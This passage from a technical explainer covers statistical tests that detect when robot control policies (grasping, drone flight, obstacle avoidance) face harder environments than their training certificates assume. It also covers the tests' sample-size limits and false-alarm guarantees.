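The square-root term accounts for sampling error in the new environments and is too small with probability at most δ′. If the result is positive, the user can conclude with confidence 1 − δ − δ′ that the expected cost is higher in the new environments than in training by at least that amount. If the environments haven't changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

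In a simulated grasping task, Farid and colleagues had a certificate of 0.1 with δ = 0.01 and allowed a total false-alarm rate of 5%. For ten new objects, the square root is 0.40, so the alarm goes off only if the average cost exceeds 0.50, which takes at least six failures. The next table gives the probability of an alarm at different true failure rates.

| New objects | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 20% fail | If 30% fail | If 50% fail |
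|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 100 | 23 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 141 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten objects, the test would almost certainly miss a failure rate three times as high as the certificate allows. A hundred objects would usually be enough to detect it, but by then the arm would have dropped about 30 of them. The test is this insensitive partly because it uses a formula that works for any cost between 0 and 1. When every run is either a success or a failure, an exact binomial test gives the same guarantee and raises the alarm at four failures out of ten.

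Farid and colleagues give a second test, which uses a p-value. This is the probability of an average cost at least as high as the one observed if the new environments were no harder than the old ones. The p-value is at most exp(−2n × excess²), where the excess is the average cost minus the certificate. Five failures out of ten give a p-value of at most 0.041. The two tests performed similarly in the experiments.

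Large changes were easy to detect. Both tests flagged a change after about four objects when the arm had to grasp bowls instead of mugs, and neither flagged new mugs. In a simulated drone task, Farid and colleagues compared their tests with two standard detectors that look for unusual outputs from the policy's neural network. They rearranged the obstacles so that the task became very slightly easier. The standard detectors flagged 95.7% and 50.9% of the test sets, while their own tests flagged 0.1%. A user who cares only about safety would prefer their tests here, because the change did no harm.

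They then flew a real drone with a certificate of 0.222, ten times in each condition. When a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second, the tests gave their strongest alarm. The depth images don't show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's outputs would have missed it. In rooms with narrower gaps, neither test reached its threshold. The reported figures imply an average cost of about 0.51 in these rooms, more than twice the certificate, but ten flights were too few to rule out chance at the required confidence.

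The guarantee therefore covers only false alarms. Farid and colleagues leave to future work a limit on missed changes and a version of the test that would use predicted costs to detect a change before the robot fails. The present test can't give a warning until the robot has already performed badly, which may be acceptable for a robot that drops mugs but not for a car. The guarantee also applies only to a single batch of runs, so testing a hundred separate batches with δ′ at 0.04 could produce up to four false alarms on average, even if the certificate is true.

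The user can check the shift limit with the same calculation by replacing the ordinary certificate with a robust one. The obstacle-avoiding robot trained on 5,000 rooms had an ordinary certificate of 0.070 and a robust certificate of 0.197 for shifts of up to 0.0819 nats. Suppose it runs in 100 new rooms, drawing a new steering rule for each. With the same error rates as before, 20 crashes would show that the new rooms are harder than the training rooms, and 33 would show that the shift exceeds the limit.

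Fewer crashes wouldn't confirm that the shift is within the limit, because the new rooms could be very different from the training rooms without being harder. For example, if every wall had been repainted, the KL divergence could be infinite even though the robot's depth sensor would give the same readings.
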